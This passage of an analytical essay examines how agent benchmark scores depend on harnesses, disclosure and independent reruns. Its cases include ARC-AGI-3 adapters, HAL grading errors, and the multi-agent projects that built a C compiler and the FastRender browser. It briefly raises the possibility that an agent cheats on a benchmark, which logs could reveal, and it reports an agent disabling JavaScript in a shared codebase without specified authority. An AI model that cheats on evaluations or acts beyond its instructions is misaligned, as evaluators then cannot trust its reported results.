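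Even so, a difference in difficulty between the sets is unlikely to explain 70 points. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a difference of 5.5 points. Most of the Strands gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain until someone runs Opus 5 in the standard harness on the public games or the Strands harness on hidden ones.

The description of the harness as the one "developers ship to production every day" also needs qualification. The toolkit is general, but the file layout and game loop come from research on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet and the defenders of Agentica disagreed over this same distinction.

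### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize gives two reasons for using the same minimal harness for every model. Differences in score are easier to attribute to the models, and a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for the task, since ordinary people can play these games without any. Chollet adds that the score should not measure the human intelligence that went into the harness.

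OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that discards the reasoning measures a configuration few customers would choose. The adapter's features are ordinary settings that any developer can switch on, so the adapter score is closer to what a user can obtain.

Both arguments are sound, but a shared harness doesn't affect all models equally. Discarding the reasoning hurts a model more if it depends on that reasoning, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model copes without it. Discarding the reasoning also makes the comparison with people less fair, because human players remember their recent thoughts. In this respect the adapter seems closer to the human test, whereas a code interpreter is further from it.

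A provider's own harness has the opposite weakness, because a difference in score between companies could come from the model or the software, and a company could add advice about the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels, which is better than choosing one. Its technical report had predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as chain-of-thought reasoning did.

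### 99.9% against 7.8%

Two published scores are useful only if people compare the right ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many news reports set that number beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had made this mistake in its own coverage. The reported difference of 92.1 points contains two changes:

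99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The new model accounts for 54.9 points under the standard harness, which is still a large improvement, and the adapter accounts for the other 37.2. A complete comparison would also include Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games, because the improvement from Sol to Astra might be larger or smaller with the adapter than without it. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't substitute for that score because it comes from the public set.

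The choice of effort level matters much less. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter scores and only 1.3 points above the maximum-effort result.

### Dividing credit between model and harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a general way to avoid such mistakes. Developers would disclose the harness behind every score. Anyone comparing models would then either use one harness for all of them or test every model in several harnesses. The second design allows a division of the variation in scores:

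total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The interaction is large when changing the harness helps some models much more than others. Faisal reports two results from ARC Prize's December update that can illustrate the calculation.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
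| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

On average, the adapter adds 38.7 points and choosing Astra over Gemini adds 11.5. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance between the four scores, the model for 8%, and the interaction for the rest. The interaction was partly unavoidable, because Astra could gain at most 29.7 points. Each company's adapter is different software, so the comparison doesn't quite meet the formula's assumptions.

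These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. Under the standard harness, the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed by 54.9 points, more than the 37.2 points Astra gained from the adapter. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. That limit makes the claim easier to satisfy, since models chosen for similar ability tend to score similarly.

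Their evidence from SWE-bench Pro has the same limitation. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. The benchmark's faulty graders may have enlarged such differences. On the repaired version, switching among three single-agent harnesses changed the scores of the two strongest models by less than 2 points.

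Another of the paper's examples comes closer to isolating the effect of a subagent. Adding a search subagent called WarpGrep to otherwise identical software raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. The paper notes that this was enough to put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But a subagent that helps every model almost equally can reverse the order of two models only if they were nearly tied or only one of them had the subagent. The 2-point gain is therefore more informative than the change in rank, and it is much smaller than the gains from better memory on ARC-AGI-3.

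## Released source code and independent reruns

Symbolica had published Agentica's prompts, so critics could read them and argue that they were specific to ARC-AGI-3. If a developer keeps its harness private, outsiders can't inspect it or rerun the test. Even an "open source" release may include only part of what a reader needs, and the doubts that remain depend on what is missing.

### What a developer can release

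| Item | Doubt that it helps to resolve |
| --- | --- |
| Harness code and prompts | Whether the harness contains answers, advice about the benchmark or extra attempts |
| Exact model, settings and date of the run | Whether two scores under one model name come from the same model |
| Environment image | Whether different software on the test machine changed the score |
| Grader version | Whether a later change in the grading explains a difference |
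| Result for each task | Whether a gain is larger than chance in a paired comparison |
| Run logs | Whether the system cheated, crashed or actually used its subagents |
| Tokens, cost and time | Whether extra computation could explain the gain |
| Software that the system produced | Whether it works outside the developer's own tests |

An environment image is a packaged copy of the software and files on the test machine. Developers often identify an image by a tag such as "latest", which they can later move to a different image. A digest is safer because it is computed from the image's contents and changes if they change.

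Per-task results are probably the easiest to publish, since a table with 120 rows would have been enough for Agentica's ARC-AGI-2 run. Logs take more space, but outsiders can use them to regrade a whole test without paying for any model calls.

### Disclosure in twelve benchmark papers

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they spent an afternoon trying to decide which to cite and still weren't sure. The reports had used different harnesses, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

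They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks were for agents and four were older static ones, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program. They gave each paper a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of up to five fields.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
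| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or gave a digest for its environment image. Removing the harness field would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down.

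The exact averages deserve little weight because one auditor scored every paper in a single pass. The scoring rules for cost also seem inconsistent. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got none for reporting similar information. If MBPP had also received none, the static average would be 0.59. The gap would still be large, but these papers are weak evidence about what developers disclose today, because most date from 2024 or earlier and they introduce benchmarks rather than multi-agent systems.

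Every score of zero in the audit was for an omission, and the auditors found no false statements. They therefore recommend that the harness itself write the omitted details to a file after each run, and they released a template for the file and small patches for two existing harnesses.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes how outside developers can get an independent rerun. The board first selects an exceptional entry from ARC Prize's community leaderboard, and a five-step process follows.

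1. The developers make the full solution public. Downloadable model weights alone are not enough.
2. ARC Prize audits the code to make sure that it follows the rules and doesn't record sensitive data or contact unknown services.
3. The developers supply a notebook on Kaggle that sets everything up and finishes in under 12 hours. It can rent computers elsewhere, but ARC Prize has to be able to start it with one click.
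4. ARC Prize replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones and runs the notebook. The run may cost at most $10,000.
5. ARC Prize accepts the new score if it agrees with the public one. The two can differ by up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Having someone other than the developer run the code on new tasks resolves doubts about both the developer's own testing and the original tasks. The rerun still tests the whole system, so a verified score doesn't show how much the subagents contributed.

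The 3-point limit is strict for a benchmark of this size. If a system would solve 70% of all such tasks, and each set has 120 independent tasks, its two scores will be within 3 points of each other only about 39% of the time. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets closely, which should improve those odds, but an honest entry could still fail by chance. The 15-point limit is much looser. If game scores were as uneven as Agentica's and the two sets were equally hard, about 96% of honest entries would pass, but a system that gained 10 points by overfitting to the public games would often pass too.

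Each verified score comes from a single run, and the cost cap limits which systems can take part. Agentica's ARC-AGI-2 run with Opus 4.6 cost well under the cap, but DreamTeam, a team of six agent roles, cost $18,000 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and would need a cheaper version to qualify. ARC Prize sets the same cap for its own tests of commercial models but evidently makes exceptions, since all its published GPT-6 Astra runs on the semi-private games cost more.

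Most entries never go through this process. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 22 results, but only five come from semi-private tasks, all on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2. All 14 ARC-AGI-3 results are unverified and come from the public games. Several are from multi-agent systems, including an evolved team of agents that scored 12.3% for $5,300 and Tycho, which can delegate building a game simulator and scored 100% for $2,986.

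### Shared reruns on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Another approach is for one group to run many agents under the same conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks with shared evaluation software. They made 21,730 attempts at tasks, spent about $40,000 and released all the logs. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

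More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The claim in the paper's abstract that it reduced accuracy in the majority of runs is a little too strong, because the 21 include ties. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two points apart. Kapoor and colleagues present the cost difference as an effect of the harness, but the models differed too.

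They also built a general-purpose agent and compared it with harnesses designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. They concluded that a general design is substantially less accurate. They didn't compare systems with and without subagents, though the same setup would suit that comparison well.

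Adding another agent to such a leaderboard is affordable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on its selection of HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. The true figure may be lower, because some of HAL's cost records were wrong.

### Errors that a rerun would repeat

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of HAL from its released logs without running any agent. One result concerned the airline tasks in τ-bench, where HAL's general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below a specialised harness. The comparison covered nine models and the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database.

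The benchmark grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. The general agent often sent a last message that didn't end it, and HAL recorded the ungraded attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised harness's attempts but 51% of the general agent's. When Liu graded the rest, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed, although the general agent still scored lower with seven of the nine models.

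Most of the increase came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database, a weakness of τ-bench that also benefits an agent that does nothing. On tasks that required changing the database, the general agent's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, but in all 23 newly passing attempts on those tasks, it had made the required change. HAL's comparison was therefore unfair to the general agent, even if the benchmark's own rule is too generous.

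Liu found two more errors in HAL's records. HAL's software counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. The doubling depends on the harness and the model's provider, so it can reverse a cost comparison between two agents. The software also listed the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records, which would mislead anyone who used those records to study how agents behave.

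HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added notices to the leaderboard, but they left the archived numbers unchanged. Rerunning HAL's code would not have exposed these errors, because the faulty code would have produced the same wrong results. Liu could find them only because HAL had also released detailed logs.

Regrading old logs with newer software can also produce wrong scores. On τ²-bench, the official regrading command misread the type of agent in four files but kept running, and it lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. Liu recommends publishing the grader version with every score and reporting on leaderboards the share of attempts that reached the grader. HAL's airline table omitted this share, which was 51% for the general agent.

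### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Outsiders can also test software that a multi-agent system has produced, including in ways its developers never tried. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, and the model calls cost just under $20,000.

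Carlini reports that the 100,000-line compiler could build a bootable version of Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. He also acknowledges that it relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, for a small part of the startup code on ordinary PCs, and that the programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC compiled with its optimizations switched off.

The agents had no orchestrator. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, then merged its changes into the common code. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, but on the Linux kernel every agent ran into the same bug and they overwrote one another's fixes. They could work on the kernel in parallel only after Carlini introduced a test program that compiled most of it with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could work on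 a different bug.

Outsiders soon built the compiler themselves. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without a compiler error, but that linking the compiled files into one program failed with about 40,000 errors. This doesn't disprove Carlini's claim, since the kernel settings, linker or compiler version may have differed. A published build script with exact versions would have made the two attempts easier to compare.

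The same author compiled the database program SQLite, which returned correct results but took over two hours on a test that took 10 seconds with unoptimized GCC. The headline slowdown of 737 times comes almost entirely from one query, which took about 98% of the running time. The other queries together were roughly ten times slower. The author attributes the slowdown to inefficient handling of variables, but by the post's estimates that would explain only a factor of about ten, and the one query was 158,000 times slower.

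Regehr (2026) looked for silent errors instead, using Csmith and YARPGen, two compiler-testing tools built by his research group. The tools generate random C programs and detect when a compiled program gives a wrong result. An earlier test by someone else had found errors in 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Carlini doesn't mention these tools among the agents' tests, so they are close to a held-out set. They exposed basic mistakes that the 99% pass rate had not revealed.

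Regehr reduced each failure he found to a short example and had OpenAI's Codex fix it. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more programs from each tool produced no errors. This is good evidence against something he had considered possible, that the agents had fitted the compiler so closely to its original tests that it could never handle C more generally. He still considers the compiler far below production compilers. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a similar verdict from the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who called it "a competent textbook implementation".

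The compiler is strong evidence that a team of agents could write a large, working program in early 2026. It provides much less evidence about whether 16 agents were better than one, because Carlini doesn't report a single-agent run with the same budget. He reports that the earlier Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile large real projects, so the newer model probably accounts for part of the result. Regehr points out that the training data of such models also contains many C compilers.

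### A browser written by hundreds of agents

Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported in January 2026 that the coding company Cursor had run hundreds of agents for close to a week on an even larger project, a web browser, and that they had written over a million lines of code. Cursor published the source code but gave no test score. Its chief executive said on X that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

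Two days after Cursor's post, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the latest 100 versions of the code compiled cleanly, automated checks were failing, and Cursor had supplied no build instructions. It suggests that the browser had never been buildable.

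That conclusion was too strong. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that Willison built the browser on 19 January, after Cursor had added instructions, and opened real websites in it. The pages were legible but had faults, such as a huge plus sign near a button on Google's home page. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

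The two bloggers tested different versions, so both reports are probably accurate. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor let agents submit code with small errors because requiring every change to be correct had slowed the whole system. At their peak, the agents made about 1,000 changes an hour, a rate at which 100 versions cover only six minutes. A release should therefore name one version that builds. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up.

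Outsiders also learned that the browser was not built entirely "from scratch". In an interview, Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin confirmed that agents had brought in existing libraries for part of the page layout and for JavaScript. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still working on it. Lin said that his instructions never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves.

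In February, the consultancy Software Improvement Group analysed the structure of the code but did not test the browser. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), it rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees, and estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The company sells the tool that produced this rating, so an independent review would be useful, but poor maintainability is a plausible result of letting so many agents write code quickly.

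Adding agents also didn't automatically speed up Cursor's work. In an early design, 20 agents shared one coordination file and got through only as much work as two or three. Separating planners from workers largely fixed this. But Cursor measured the improvement mostly by the volume of changes and published no comparison with fewer agents on the same budget. A better measure would be how many standard browser tests the program passes per dollar.

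### Why open code may give a different score

A rerun requires the same model, which outsiders often can't get. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so "GPT-4o" in two papers may refer to different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers had replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services such as OpenRouter could supply a compressed version under the same name. A model can also become unavailable, as one did before Kim and colleagues finished comparing team designs.

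Even if the model stays the same, the software and websites around it can change. An update to OpenAI's interface broke several of HAL's agents by removing a setting they relied on. Website changes broke some of OSWorld's tasks. Running tasks on saved copies of websites avoids this second problem, but it doesn't measure how well an agent searches the current web.

Chance also limits how closely a rerun can match the original result. If ARC-AGI-2 results vary as much as SWE-bench results do, two runs of an unchanged system on the same 120 tasks will differ by more than 4 points over a third of the time. Anyone planning a rerun should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result. They should also use the same models and inputs, which Wang's rerun of recursive language models did not do.

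### What developers may need to keep private

Held-out tasks lose most of their value once they are public. Even a private test can leak, because to test commercial models, testers have to send the tasks to their owners' servers. ARC Prize requires those companies to agree not to keep the data, and it plans a new version of its benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. That signal becomes less useful as scores approach 100%, because the gap has to shrink anyway.

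Run logs can reveal answers too. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes and provides a script to decrypt them. This presumably makes the answers less likely to end up in training data, while anyone who wants to check a result can still read the logs, as Liu did.

Companies may also have good commercial reasons to keep a harness private. A trusted tester can then run the system and publish the settings, scores and costs without releasing the code. ARC Prize does this for large commercial models, but only if their interfaces earn more than $10 million a month. Its reasoning is that widely used products are less likely to be tuned to one benchmark. A small company would generally have to publish its harness code to get a verified score.

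Readers then have to trust the tester, so they also need to check its independence. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. Under its policy, donors get no influence over results and no access to hidden tasks, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. An outside academic panel reviews the methods but not every result.

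A private test can also include an ablation, if the developer gives the tester a second version of the system with subagents switched off.
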